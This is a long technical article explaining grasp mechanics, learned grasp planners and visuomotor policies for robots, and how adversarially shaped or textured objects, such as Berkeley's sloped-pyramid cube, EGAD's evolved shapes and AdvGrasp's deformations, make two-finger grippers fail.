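# Adversarial Objects and Textures Against Learned Robotic Grasping and Manipulation

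## How robots learn to grasp, and the ways an object can defeat them

In robotics, an adversarial object is a physical thing that someone has shaped, coloured or placed so that a robot with a learned grasping system fails to pick it up or fails at the task around it. Adversarial patches and textures have the same purpose. Patches are flat printed patterns laid in the camera's view, and textures cover the surface of an object or a piece of furniture. Designers usually run a computer search that tries many small changes against the robot's neural network, or a similar one, and keeps those that make the robot do worse.

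This subject combines decades of engineering research on the mechanics of grasping with computer vision research, which has shown since the 2010s that small, deliberate changes to an image can cause a neural network to make errors. When the network guides a robot arm, such an error can make the fingers close in the wrong place, so that the object falls or stays on the table. Robots also drop ordinary objects, so researchers need to understand what makes a grasp hold before they can tell what difference an adversarial object makes.

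### What holds an object between two fingers

Most of the experiments in this field use a parallel-jaw gripper, a robot hand with two flat fingers that close towards each other. A finger can push on a surface but cannot pull on it. Friction also lets it drag the surface sideways, up to a limit. If $f_n$ is the force straight into the surface, $f_t$ the sideways force and $\mu$ the coefficient of friction, Coulomb's rule for the limit is

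$$|f_t| \le \mu f_n.$$

The forces that obey this rule form a friction cone around the surface normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface. The cone's half-angle is $\arctan\mu$, or about 27° for $\mu = 0.5$. The finger stays in place under a force inside the cone and slides under a force outside it.

When two fingers squeeze an object, they push along the line that joins their contacts. If that line lies inside both friction cones, neither finger slips, and roboticists call the grasp antipodal. Tedrake's *Robotic Manipulation* (2020), a set of MIT course notes, uses a stricter definition, in which the surface normals at the two contacts point in exactly opposite directions along one line. It recommends such grasps as a rule of thumb, even when the robot has almost no information about the object.

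A box with vertical sides passes the test easily, because the line between the fingers runs straight along both normals. Now lean each side inwards by 30°, like a roof, and let the fingertips touch the slopes. The line makes an angle of 30° with each normal, which is outside a 27° cone, so the fingers slide up the slopes and close on air. Pressing harder does not help, since the sideways part of the force grows in step with the normal part. (Researchers at Berkeley built an "adversarial cube" on this principle.)

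Besides not slipping when the fingers squeeze, the object has to stay in the grip under its own weight. The lecture slides *Object Manipulation*, by Bennewitz, Dengler and Menon, give the heaviest mass that a two-finger grip can lift as $2\mu F/g$, where $F$ is the squeezing force and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. A gripper that presses with 20 newtons at $\mu = 0.5$ can lift about 2 kg. A film of oil that lowers $\mu$ to 0.1 reduces this to 0.4 kg.

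Weight can also turn an object in the hand. Engineers therefore combine force and torque into one six-dimensional vector, the wrench, and ask whether the contact forces can balance the wrench that gravity applies. Tedrake gives the example of a robot holding a heavy hammer by the far end of its handle. A 0.6 kg hammer with its centre of mass 25 cm from the fingers produces a torque of about 1.5 newton-metres around the line between the fingers, and two ideal point contacts cannot resist any torque around that line. Rubber fingertips do somewhat better because they touch the object over a small patch, which resists twisting roughly in proportion to how hard the fingers squeeze.

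The strongest condition in the textbooks is force closure. *The Synthesis of Force Closure Grasps in the Plane* (Nguyen, 1985) defines it as a grasp through which the fingers can exert any force and any torque on the object, and notes that two point contacts need friction to achieve it. Real grasps vary in how well they resist disturbances, so planners tend to use a score instead, such as the size of the smallest disturbing wrench (a combined force and torque) that would break the grasp. Since a robot never knows the friction or the object's position exactly, planners often average that score over plausible errors in both.

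### Grasp-quality networks

The calculation above needs the object's exact shape, but a robot facing an unknown object has only a camera. A grasp-quality network instead takes an image and a candidate grasp and predicts how likely the grasp is to succeed. The best-known one is GQ-CNN, introduced in *Dex-Net 2.0* (Mahler, Liang and colleagues, 2017) and built at Berkeley for a gripper that comes straight down onto a table.

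A depth camera above the table returns an image in which each pixel records a distance. The planner looks for sharp jumps in depth, which mark the object's edges, draws random pairs of edge pixels, and keeps the pairs that pass an antipodal test. This gives several hundred candidates. For each one it crops and rotates the image so that the grasp sits in the centre, shrinks the crop to 32 by 32 pixels, and feeds it to the network along with the gripper's height. The network returns a score between 0 and 1. The robot throws out grasps it cannot reach and grasps that would hit the table, and carries out the best of the rest:

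$$\pi(y) = \arg\max_{u \in C} Q_\theta(u, y),$$

where $y$ is the depth image, $C$ the set of allowed candidates and $Q_\theta$ the network. Planning took 0.8 seconds, and the robot then moved without looking again.

Mahler and colleagues produced GQ-CNN's main training set without a robot. They rendered noisy depth images of 1,500 three-dimensional models and computed labels for 6.7 million grasps. They labeled a grasp a success if the mechanical calculation showed that it was robust to small errors in position and friction and if the gripper hit nothing on the way. GQ-CNN therefore learned to predict the result of the friction-cone calculation from a depth image, with a friction coefficient that averaged 0.5. Its prediction can be wrong because it infers the wrong shape. Even with the correct shape, it can be wrong about an oily object, because a depth image doesn't show the oil.

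Because the robot takes the $\arg\max$ and executes only the top candidate, a single false high score among hundreds of sensible ones is enough to cause a failure. Such scores occur even without an attacker. In the Dex-Net experiments, the camera sometimes failed to measure thin parts of an object, and the planner sent a finger into what looked like free space. The network also rated some collisions as robust grasps, and it gave scores above zero to several grasps that missed the object entirely, probably because the training set contained no such cases.

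Later networks dropped the sampling step. Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2018), in *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping*, trained a network that outputs a quality, an angle and a finger width for every pixel at once. It has about 62,000 parameters, compared with GQ-CNN's 18 million, and the whole pipeline runs in 19 milliseconds, fast enough to correct the grasp while the arm is moving. Kumra, Joshi and Sahin (2019), in *Antipodal Robotic Grasping using Generative Residual Convolutional Neural Network*, used a similar design that accepts colour as well as depth. Adding colour improved accuracy, but it also meant that a pattern printed on an object can affect the predicted grasp.

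### 6-DoF grasp detectors

A gripper that only approaches from directly above cannot grasp a mug's handle from the side. A 6-DoF (six degrees of freedom) grasp detector can propose such a grasp because it predicts three coordinates for the gripper's position and three for its orientation. Its input is usually a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points that a depth camera measures on visible surfaces.

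Murali, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2025), in *GraspGen*, describe a representative system from NVIDIA in two parts. Its generator works by diffusion. During training the program takes a grasp $g$ that is known to succeed, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to get $\tilde g$, and asks the network $\phi$ to guess the noise from the noisy grasp, the step number $t$ and the object's point cloud $X$:

$$L = \|\epsilon - \phi(t, \tilde g, X)\|^2.$$

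At run time, the generator starts with random grasp poses and repeatedly subtracts the noise it predicts in them. After ten steps, the poses are positioned around the object. A second network, the discriminator, then scores each pose.

GraspGen uses a discriminator because a generator trained only on successful grasps also produces bad ones. Some of its poses cut slightly into the object, and a few float far away from it. Murali and colleagues ran the generator on about 7,000 objects with 2,000 grasps each, simulated every grasp, and trained the discriminator on the results so that it learned to recognise the generator's mistakes. *MVB-Grasp* (2026) draws 800 scored candidates per scene from GraspGen. Other detectors tie their output more closely to the visible surface. Contact-GraspNet, as *GraspFoM* (2026) summarises it, builds each grasp around a predicted contact point. GraspGen's successor,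 *GraspGen-X* (2026), also takes the gripper's shape as input, so that one model can work with many grippers.

GraspGen takes the points of a single object as input, so a separate image model must first segment that object from the scene. If the segmentation is wrong, GraspGen generates grasps from the wrong points.

### Visuomotor policies

A visuomotor policy maps camera images directly to robot actions, without computing an explicit grasp first. Most learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task many times while the system records images and movements, and the network learns to reproduce the person's movements when it receives similar images. Policies often output a chunk of several future actions, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy processes new images.

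A diffusion policy generates the chunk in the way GraspGen generates a pose: it starts from noise and removes the noise step by step, conditioned on the images. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that also reads a written instruction. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, write it as

$$\hat a_{t:t+H} = f_{\text{VLA}}(o_{<t}, \ell),$$

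where $o_{<t}$ is what the robot has observed so far, $\ell$ the instruction and $\hat a_{t:t+H}$ the next $H$ actions. Some VLAs produce the actions one after another, as a language model produces words. Others use flow matching, a relative of diffusion. In training, the program blends a recorded action with noise, $a^\tau = (1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau a$, and the network learns which way to move from the blend towards the clean action.

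A VLA reacts to what it sees without explicitly predicting what its actions will do. A world action model (WAM) adds that prediction. Lu and colleagues distinguish two designs. The joint design models future observations and actions together, $p(o_{t:t+H}, a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{<t}, \ell)$. The plan-then-act design first generates a picture of the future and then works out which actions would lead there. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the field has moved to joint designs, partly because the prediction loss also trains the action part of the network. Some of these models skip the future frames when they run on a robot. Predicting the future does not necessarily protect a robot against a misleading picture. The same paper reports that physical understanding in the leading video generators is poor and is uncorrelated with how realistic their videos look.

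A policy that takes new camera images as it moves can recover from one bad frame, which makes it harder for an attacker to mislead than a planner that uses a single image. It is also easier to mislead in another way, because a patch on the table stays in view frame after frame, and each wrong movement takes the arm further from the situations in the training demonstrations.

### Adversarial examples, on the screen and on the table

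The usual definition of an adversarial example comes from image classification. Take an image $x$ with correct answer $y$, a network $f$, and a loss $L$ that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the pixels that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y).$$

The bound limits the change in each pixel to at most $\epsilon$, commonly a few per cent of the brightness range, so that a person won't notice it. To find $\delta$, the attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the harmful direction, clips the result to the bound and repeats. Against a grasp-quality network, the attacker could pick a bad grasp and raise its score until it ranks highest.

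In this digital threat model, the attacker alters the image after the camera has taken it. Anyone with that much access to a robot's computer could often command the motors directly, so the attack is more useful for probing the network than as a realistic threat.

In the physical case the attacker never touches the pixels. The attacker controls some thing in the scene, with design parameters $\theta$, and the camera does the rest:

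$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta} L(f(R(\theta)), y),$$

where $R(\theta)$ is the image that the camera records with the thing in place. The set $\Theta$ now holds what a printer can print or a hand can put down. Invisibility usually drops out of the problem, and a patch may be as garish as it likes so long as it is small enough to be plausible. In exchange the attacker loses control of the lighting and the viewpoint, and commonly compensates with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the average effect over many sampled views.

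An attack's effect depends heavily on what the attacker can change. A surface pattern changes the image but not the mechanics of the grasp, unless the ink is slippery. A flat print should have very little effect on a network that uses only depth. But surface finish can cause problems. Morrison and colleagues found that their depth camera returned no valid data on many black or reflective objects, and Kumra and colleagues report poor grasps on a transparent bottle. Changing the object's shape alters both the image and the forces. Changing its position can do the same without any design work, since an object pushed into the corner of a bin may leave no room for a second finger.

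Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and wants. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients through them, while a black-box attacker can only observe outputs, or must prepare the attack on a substitute network and hope it carries over. The substitute is often the practical choice on a real robot, where every observation requires a physical trial. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any failure, while a targeted attack must cause a particular wrong result, such as the arm reaching for a decoy. Papers report either a task success rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot completes its task, or an attack success rate, which is the share in which the attack achieves its stated aim. Converting one rate to the other requires knowing that aim and how often the robot fails without the attack.

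Grasping papers use "adversarial" in a looser sense as well. Mahler and colleagues tested GQ-CNN on eight 3D-printed objects with "adversarial geometry", meaning smooth curved surfaces and narrow openings. They picked these objects by hand, and nobody optimised anything against the network. Morrison and colleagues reused the set, and describe many of its surfaces as "difficult or impossible to grasp". Kumra and colleagues printed ten objects of a similar kind. (Tedrake uses the word for something else again, a disturbing wrench that a good grasp should resist.)

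Robots do fairly well on these objects. GQ-CNN succeeded in 93% of trials, though after extra training on synthetic images of the same eight objects. Morrison's network, without such training, succeeded in 67 of 80 grasps, compared with 110 of 120 on household items. Kumra's succeeded in 93 of 100, compared with 334 of 350. In the Dex-Net trials, a baseline that picked an antipodal candidate at random succeeded 58% of the time, and a planner that matched the camera's view to stored models of the objects reached 95%. Good grasps therefore existed on nearly all of these objects, and most of the difficulty lay in choosing one. A high success rate on "adversarial objects" in this sense is evidence about how a robot handles awkward shapes, not about whether it can resist an attack.

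### Three reasons a robot can fail

A robot can fail for any of three reasons when it tries to grasp an object designed to defeat it, and each calls for a different remedy.

The network may misjudge a graspable object. Suppose a wooden block 4 cm wide has two flat, parallel sides, and someone adds a few millimetres of relief to its top. The network now scores a grasp across one corner at 0.9 and the obvious grasp across the middle at 0.3. The fingers close on the corner and the block spins away. The gripper would have lifted the block if it had been 2 cm further to the left. This kind of failure is the closest analogue of an adversarial example in image classification, and better training or a second sensor might fix it.

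The object may be physically hard to hold. Suppose a greased steel bar weighs 3 kg, and the gripper presses with 20 newtons at a friction coefficient of 0.1. By the formula above, the gripper can lift only 0.4 kg. No grasp would lift the bar, so a network would be right to score every candidate near zero. Lifting the bar would take a stronger gripper or different fingertips.

Any unfamiliar object may also disrupt the policy. Suppose a policy has learned to put a cup on a saucer from fifty demonstrations, all on the same bare table. A researcher lays an optimised patch beside the cup and the arm misses, but a folded tea towel in the same spot would have made it miss too. The failure is real, but the optimisation contributed nothing to it, and more varied demonstrations would be the natural first remedy.

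Each explanation can be checked in its own way. For the block, an experimenter can place the gripper by hand, or calculate the mechanics of all possible grasps, to see whether a good one existed. If the calculation finds no good grasp, the object itself caused the failure. For the policy, the experimenter needs a control, either an ordinary item or a random pattern of the same size in the same place, because grasping systems often fail even when nothing adversarial is present. Murali and colleagues cite a home-robot project in which the grasp model alone accounted for 30 failures in 375 trials, and a simulated benchmark on which leading systems had succeeded less than 20% of the time.

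The causes can also occur together, especially when the attacker changes an object's shape. A bump that misleads the network may also worsen the contact under the finger, and either effect can lower the success rate. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to compare the network's predicted score with the measured outcome for the same grasp, before and after the change. If both fall, the object has become harder to hold and the network's score reflects this.

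## Shapes optimised to leave a two-finger gripper nothing to hold

The adversarial cube comes from a Berkeley project that carried the idea of an adversarial example over from images to solid shapes. Wang, Tseng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Grasp Objects*, define such an object as one that is physically similar to a given object but much less graspable for a specified grasping policy. Written as an optimisation problem, the designer starts from an object $O$ and searches for a shape $S$ that solves

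$$\min_{S}\; G(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(S, O) \le \epsilon,$$

where $G$ measures how graspable a shape is, $d$ measures how far it has moved from the original, and $\epsilon$ is the allowance. The limit on $d$ has the same role as the limit on pixel changes in an image attack. Without it the problem would be trivial, since no gripper can pick up a ball that is wider than its fingers can open.

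### How the search scored a shape

Wang and colleagues took $G$ from Dex-Net 1.0, an earlier Berkeley collection of 3D models with precomputed grasps. Its reliability measure is a mechanical calculation on the object's exact shape. No camera image enters it and no neural network produces it, so the search had no network's mistakes to exploit. It could lower the score only by making the shape mechanically worse to hold, at least according to the formula. (A later project, *AdvGrasp* (2025), also targets the mechanics, by deforming objects so that they become harder to lift and to hold steady.)

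The calculation begins with a single grasp. *Improving Robotic Grasping Ability Through Deep Shape Generation* (2022) gives the formula, which roboticists call the Ferrari-Canny metric:

$$Q = \min_{w}\; \max_{f \in FC} \frac{\|w\|}{\|f\|}.$$

Here $w$ is a disturbing wrench, $f$ stands for the forces the fingers apply, and $FC$ is the friction cone. The score is the size of the smallest disturbance that would break the grasp, per unit of finger force. A grip that easily resists a sideways push but hardly resists a twist scores low because of the twist. The robust version averages this score over small errors in position and friction.

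Both the 2022 paper and Mahler and colleagues count a grasp as good if its robust score is above 0.002. Only about 21% of the examples in GQ-CNN's training set met this threshold, even though every example in the set started from an antipodal pair of contacts.

The Berkeley method reduces an object's many possible grasps to one number. A program samples antipodal grasps over the whole surface, scores each one, and takes the 75th percentile, the score that a quarter of the grasps exceed. This description comes from *EGAD! an Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset for diversity and reproducibility* (Morrison, Corke and Leitner, 2020), which borrowed the method.

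Graspability, the 75th percentile of an object's sampled grasp scores, depends on how common good grasps are, so it can be low even when the best grasp is excellent. Suppose that 20 of an object's 100 sampled grasps score 0.004 and the other 80 score 0.0005. The 75th percentile is then 0.0005, which makes the object look very hard to hold, but a planner that picks the best grasp still has 20 excellent options. A 30% fall in graspability therefore does not mean that a robot will drop the object 30% more often.

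### Three algorithms for removing good grasps

Two of Wang and colleagues' algorithms alter antipodal faces, the pairs of surfaces that a gripper could squeeze between its fingers. They move the faces' vertices (corners) so that the surfaces no longer point in exactly opposite directions, while geometric constraints keep the shape close to the original. One algorithm moves the vertices at random and the other systematically.

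Evan Ackerman covered the work in an IEEE Spectrum article, which Low (2019) reposted in *Adversarial Objects Train Robots To Improve Ability To Grasp*. He describes the random approach using a cuboctahedron, which has eight triangular and six square faces. Each face of a regular cuboctahedron is parallel to the one opposite it, so a gripper has seven pairs to choose from. The researchers moved the vertices at random in simulation until no two surfaces directly opposed each other.

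The third algorithm uses a neural network to generate classes of shapes. It represents each shape as a signed distance function, a three-dimensional grid in which every cell stores its distance to the object's surface, negative if the cell is inside the object. The surface lies where the values cross zero. This format lets a network output a solid object much as it would output an image.

Wang and colleagues produced the grids with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator proposes shapes and a discriminator learns to tell them from a set of examples. As the two train against each other, the generator's shapes come to resemble the examples. The cross-entropy method then steers the generator towards shapes that are hard to grasp. In each round, the program generates a batch of shapes, scores them, and keeps the least graspable as examples for the next round. The method needs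 only the scores and no gradients, which is convenient when the score comes from random sampling.

Mahler and colleagues had already used the cross-entropy method to find good grasps rather than prevent them. Their planner repeatedly drew new candidates around the grasps that GQ-CNN scored highest. With this addition, the robot succeeded in 94 of 100 attempts on 40 household objects, but planning took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.8.

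Wang and colleagues measured how much each algorithm reduced graspability for three classes of object. One class was bottles from ShapeNet, a large library of 3D models.

| Algorithm | Intersected cylinders | Intersected prisms | ShapeNet bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbation | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Systematic perturbation | 32% | 11% | 21% |
| Cross-entropy method with GAN | 22% | 36% | 17% |

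The systematic algorithm never did better than the random one, and on bottles it did clearly worse. Of the three algorithms, the GAN had by far the largest effect on prisms, a 36% reduction in graspability, and the smallest effect on the other two classes. That reduction still leaves almost two-thirds of the original graspability, so some good grasps probably survive on most of these shapes. Wang and colleagues also 3D-printed adversarial objects and report that physical experiments confirmed the effect of all three algorithms.

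### The cube, worked through

The easiest printed object to analyse is a cube with a shallow pyramid on each of three faces. Ackerman reports that the smallest pyramid has a slope of 10°. Each pyramid is opposite a flat face, so no two opposite faces are parallel.

Leaving the other three faces flat avoids giving the gripper parallel slopes to hold. If two opposite faces carried identical pyramids, each slope on one face would be parallel to the diagonally opposite slope on the other, and a gripper could turn by 10° and squeeze the two slopes squarely.

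On a cube with 5 cm faces, each slope runs 2.5 cm from the edge of the face to its centre. The pyramid therefore rises by

$$25\ \text{mm} \times \tan 10^\circ \approx 4.4\ \text{mm}.$$

A depth camera could easily miss this. Mahler and colleagues trained GQ-CNN on images with simulated depth errors whose standard deviation was about 5 mm, slightly more than the height of the pyramid. A slope covers many pixels, so a network could in principle average out much of the error and detect the tilt. But the fingers go on the sides of the cube, which a camera above the table sees almost edge-on, so the pyramid does little more than widen the outline by up to 4.4 mm.

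The effect on friction is also small. Suppose the fingers close at right angles to a flat face. The finger on the other side meets a slope that leans 10° away from the direction of the squeeze, and it slides only if 10° is more than the half-angle of the friction cone:

$$\arctan \mu < 10^\circ, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \mu < \tan 10^\circ \approx 0.18.$$

The Dex-Net calculations assumed a friction coefficient of around 0.5, far above this limit. The gripper can also turn by 5° so the two contacts share the tilt equally. Each finger then needs only $\mu > \tan 5^\circ \approx 0.09$, a little less than the 0.1 of the oily fingertip in the earlier example. According to this model, almost any gripper should hold the cube by its shallowest pyramid.

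### Predicted to succeed every time, and dropped

In the test that Ackerman describes, a Dex-Net policy computed grasps for the objects in simulation and predicted that they would succeed 100% of the time. When a real parallel-jaw gripper with point-contact fingers tried to pick up the printed objects, it succeeded 13% of the time on the cubes and cuboctahedra.

Ackerman calls the tests preliminary and doesn't give the number of trials, so the 13% is rather imprecise. It could come from 2 successes in 15 attempts or 13 in 100. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 40% in the first case and about 21% in the second, but the prediction was badly wrong in either case.

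The change of shape seems to have caused the drops. The same gripper could hold an ordinary cube, according to a photo caption in Tech in Japan's *Special objects that are difficult to grab robots*, a translation of Ackerman's article. Because the policy ran on the objects in simulation, the drops probably did not happen because a real camera failed to see the slopes. Ackerman does mention that ordinary robots might miss the slopes and take the object for a plain cube.

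He attributes the drops to the object's tendency to twist when pinched on an angled surface. For a rough estimate, suppose the fingers squeeze the 5 cm cube with 20 newtons and the sloping contact has no friction. The slope turns part of the squeeze into a sideways push of $20 \times \tan 10^\circ \approx 3.5$ newtons. This push acts about 5 cm from the other fingertip, so it produces a torque of about 0.18 newton-metres around that fingertip. The weight of a 150 g cube held 1 cm from its centre of mass produces only 0.015 newton-metres. Squeezing harder increases the torque from the slope in proportion to the force.

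Friction at the slope cancels this torque if the coefficient is above 0.18. So for a cube held by its shallowest pyramid, the simple model does not explain a success rate of 13% unless the fingertips were very slippery. One possible reason for a worse grip is that 10° was only the smallest slope. If the cube lies with its shallowest pyramid pointing up, a gripper coming from above must use one of the steeper ones, and a 20° slope needs a coefficient of 0.36 under a straight squeeze.

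Sloped faces also leave less room for positioning error. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the friction cone has a half-angle of 17°. The contact on a plain cube can therefore be misaligned by up to 17° before the finger slides, but a 10° slope reduces that margin to 7°. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), which designed a set of objects for robots to stack, likewise notes that a cube tolerates large errors in the gripper's position, whereas an object with two non-parallel faces requires accurate position and orientation. Hard, pointed fingertips worsen the problem because they barely resist twisting.

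People also struggle to hold these shapes with only two fingers. Tech in Japan reports that the researchers put on thimbles, pinched the objects with two fingers and found them difficult to lift. In Fast Company's *Why It's So Hard for Robots to Get a Grip*, the reporter tried to pick up a lumpy printed shape the size of a large potato in the Berkeley lab. The reporter pinched the part most like a handle between thumb and forefinger, and the shape slipped out at once. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the problem is the contact between finger and object, since people had trouble even though they could see the shapes clearly.

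The cube therefore doesn't fit neatly into either of the first two causes of failure. The planner's predicted success rate stayed at 100% while the measured rate was 13%, but the error probably came from its model of how fingers touch surfaces, which a better camera would not correct. The cube is also not impossible to hold, since the friction calculation allows a good grasp with softer or more accurately placed fingers.

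### Evolving objects from easy to hard

The Berkeley algorithms modify a given object to make it harder to grasp. Morrison and colleagues wanted a graded collection of objects that would show at what point a robot begins to fail. They used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites to fill a 25-by-25 grid, with shape complexity along one axis and grasping difficulty along the other. They measured difficulty by the 75th-percentile score from Berkeley, over a range from 0.004 (easy) to 0.0005 (hard).

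Complexity depends on the corners of the shape. For each vertex, the program adds up the angles of the faces that meet there and subtracts the total from 360°. Three right angles meet at each corner of a cube, so each corner gives 90°. The program sorts these values into bins and computes their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of vertices in bin $b$. All eight corners of a cube fall into the same bin, so its complexity is zero. A lumpy object has corners of many kinds and gets a high value.

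Each object begins as a small neural network that takes the coordinates of a point in space and returns a number. The point is solid if the number passes a threshold. The program evaluates the network at 25 × 25 × 25 points, turns the result into a smooth surface and removes details too fine to print.

In each of 2,000 rounds, the program takes 100 of these networks from the grid and alters them by adding or removing connections, changing weights or combining two networks into one. It then measures the new shapes and places each in the matching cell. Each cell holds up to four objects. If a fifth is added, the program discards the one geometrically most similar to the rest of the collection. The program doesn't favour difficult shapes, so it fills the easy cells as well as the hard ones.

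This produced 2,331 objects, which fill 93% of the grid's cells. The 1,497 models from Dex-Net 2.0 cover 37%, and the 78 scanned household items in the widely used YCB set cover 3%. Some cells at the extremes stayed empty because evolution found no very simple shapes that were hard to grasp and no very complex ones that were easy. The Berkeley cube is a simple shape that real fingers dropped, so its physical result would put it in the empty corner for simple, hard-to-grasp shapes. Its computed score would probably put it elsewhere, because the same kind of calculation rated its grasps as reliable.

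For tests on real robots, Morrison and colleagues chose 49 objects arranged in a 7 by 7 grid, from A0 (simplest and easiest) to G6 (most complex and hardest). Anyone with a 3D printer can reproduce them and scale them to fit a particular gripper. Scaling matters because an object's size relative to the gripper affects how hard it is to grasp, and this effect differs from shape to shape. The recommended maximum for an object's smallest dimension is 80% of the gripper's opening.

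### What a real robot did with the evolved objects

The team tested GG-CNN, their per-pixel network from 2018, on a Franka Emika Panda arm with silicone fingertips. For each attempt, the robot took one depth image, carried out the best predicted grasp from above, and had to lift the object 40 cm and hold it. It made 20 attempts on each object, 980 in total.

The network succeeded 58% of the time. Its success rate fell from 69% on the seven easiest objects to 40% on the seven hardest, so the score predicts real difficulty to some extent. The same network had succeeded 84% of the time on the eight difficult Dex-Net objects, and Morrison and colleagues attribute its lower overall rate here to harder and more complex shapes.

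The robot failed 31% of the time on the easiest row, even though these objects have plenty of good grasps by the mechanical score, so most of those failures must have come from its choice of grasp or its execution. GG-CNN sets the depth of the fingers relative to the centre of the grasp, which often made the grip too shallow on round objects. It also tended to grasp long objects across the middle. Object E0 has sloping sides and flat ends, and the robot kept closing on the slopes when it could have held the object lengthways by its ends. Morrison and colleagues suspect this habit came from the training images, in which long objects nearly always had crosswise grasps, and expect better training data to correct it.

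This long object shows a network misjudging a graspable object much more clearly than the Berkeley cube does, although nobody had optimised it against GG-CNN. Other failures involved how the gripper approached the object. Object C2 offers few places to grip from directly above, and a gripper approaching from the side would have more options. Some objects had hollows, and the fingers hit the surface around them.

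Several objects were easier to grasp than their scores predicted. E5 and D6 are covered in sharp bumps, which should make a grip with rigid fingers unstable, but the robot held them well because its silicone tips moulded to the bumps. The mechanical score therefore underestimated how well soft fingers grip bumpy objects, while a similar calculation at Berkeley greatly overestimated how well hard pointed fingers grip smooth slopes. Both scores depended on an assumed fingertip that differed from the real one.

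### Why Dex-Net 2.0 did so much better

GQ-CNN's 93% on its eight "adversarial" objects seems hard to reconcile with 13%, given that both results come from Berkeley. The 93% came from a demanding test. An operator shook each object in a box and tipped it onto the table, without knowing which planner would choose the grasp. A grasp counted only if the gripper still held the object after lifting, carrying and shaking it. Each planner had ten attempts per object, so the 93% has a margin of error of six percentage points.

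But the robot had two advantages over the gripper in the later test. It had silicone fingertips designed for grasping, and no algorithm had altered its eight objects to remove their good grasps. Even random antipodal grasps held these objects more than four times as often as the point-contact gripper held its own with grasps that the software rated as certain to succeed.

GQ-CNN's extra training had also included 189,000 synthetic examples of the test objects. A version trained only on those examples reached 83%, and one trained on 400 real grasps of the same objects reached 80%. The main training set therefore helped as well, though the margins of error overlap with 80 trials each. The version trained without simulated camera noise reached 78%, the lowest result of any GQ-CNN version.

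Familiarity may have mattered more than geometry, because the robot had less trouble with known shapes that the researchers had picked for being difficult than with ordinary household objects it had not seen before. On ten such household objects, GQ-CNN without the extra training succeeded in 80% of 50 attempts. The success rate of the planner that matches the camera's view to stored models fell much further, from 95% on the eight known shapes to 52%.

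### Other fingers, and suction

Since the fingertip matters so much, a different gripper might be the simplest remedy for these shapes. *SDRS* (2024), which presents a simulator that can optimise the shape of a robot's parts, tested this in simulation. At first, friction was too low for its parallel-jaw gripper to hold any of the four test objects. The program then built each jaw from 156 small blocks and adjusted them to reduce the object's movement relative to the gripper. The resulting jaws had a different outline and new holes or gaps, and they held all four objects. Jaws designed with two versions of an older method, which bends the jaw's surface without such changes, still dropped some of the objects in each case.

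Some grippers don't need an object to have parallel faces. Physics Today's *A universal robot gripper* describes a latex bag full of ground coffee that settles around an object and goes rigid when a pump removes the air. It should hold the adversarial cube about as well as a plain one, because the bag conforms to a 10° slope as easily as to a flat face.

Suction should also work on the cube. A suction cup needs only a single flat, airtight surface, so the angle of the opposite face doesn't matter. Ambi Robotics, a company that Mahler co-founded, says in its description of Dex-Net 4.0 that vacuum grippers easily hold flat, nonporous surfaces such as boxes but may fail on very small or porous objects. The adversarial cube still has three whole flat faces, so a cup could lift it unless the printed plastic leaked air. The spiky EGAD objects that soft fingers held so well would probably be much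 harder to lift with suction, because a cup cannot seal over sharp bumps.

Ackerman reports that the Berkeley researchers planned to test their objects with other grippers and suction to find out which shapes would be hardest to pick up. By then Dex-Net was moving towards robots with both kinds of tool. Dell's *What Robots Can't Grasp* describes Dex-Net 4.0 as a system that has a neural network for its parallel-jaw gripper and another for its suction arm, and uses them to choose which tool should pick up an object. To defeat such a robot, a shape must have neither a pair of faces the gripper can squeeze nor a smooth patch the suction arm can seal against. This is a much tighter constraint than the adversarial cube was designed to meet.

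## Deforming an everyday object so that a chosen grasp fails

*AdvGrasp*, by a team based mainly at the University of Science and Technology of China, starts with an ordinary object and one grasp that holds it, then reshapes the object until that grasp fails. This goal is narrower than that of the Berkeley algorithms, which were designed to remove the good grasps from a whole object. The team argues that trying to spoil every grasp at once makes the search much harder and often leaves the object noticeably misshapen.

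A grasp here means a set of contact points and the forces the fingers apply at them. The search lowers two mechanical scores for that grasp, lift capability and grasp stability.

### Scoring the lift and the hold

Lift capability is the weight that a grasp can carry per unit of squeezing force:

$$LC = \max_{F_\perp \in \mathcal{G}(w_g)} \frac{\|w_g\|}{\|F_\perp\|}.$$

$w_g$ is the wrench that gravity applies, and $\mathcal{G}(w_g)$ contains every set of normal forces that lets the fingers balance it. The maximum corresponds to the gentlest squeeze that works. If the fingers hold two vertical faces level with the centre of mass, they only have to stop the object from sliding down. If they hold it off to one side, its weight also twists it, and they may have to squeeze harder to stop it turning. The search can therefore lower this score by shifting the object's centre of mass away from the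 line between the fingers.

Grasp stability is the Ferrari-Canny metric, the size of the smallest disturbing wrench that would break the grasp. To compute it, Ferrari and Canny, in *Planning Optimal Grasps* (1992), replace each friction cone with a pyramid, whose edges are the most slanted forces the finger can apply without slipping. Each edge force, together with the torque it produces, gives one point in the six-dimensional space of wrenches. The convex hull of these points (the smallest convex solid that contains them all) holds every wrench the fingers can produce with one unit of force. The stability score is the distance from the origin to the nearest face of the hull:

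$$GS = \min_{S \,\in\, \text{faces of the hull}} \text{dist}(0, S).$$

A two-dimensional example that ignores torque shows how a change of shape lowers this score. Two fingers squeeze a block from the left and right with a friction coefficient of 0.6 and a combined normal force of 1 newton. The hull is a rectangle with corners at $(\pm 1, \pm 0.6)$. Its nearest side is 0.6 from the origin, so the grip can withstand a push of 0.6 newtons in its weakest direction. If one face leans by 20°, the hull becomes lopsided and its nearest side is 0.42 from the origin. The grip's strength in its weakest direction falls by 30%, although the grasp is still antipodal because the lean is within the friction cone's half-angle of 31°.

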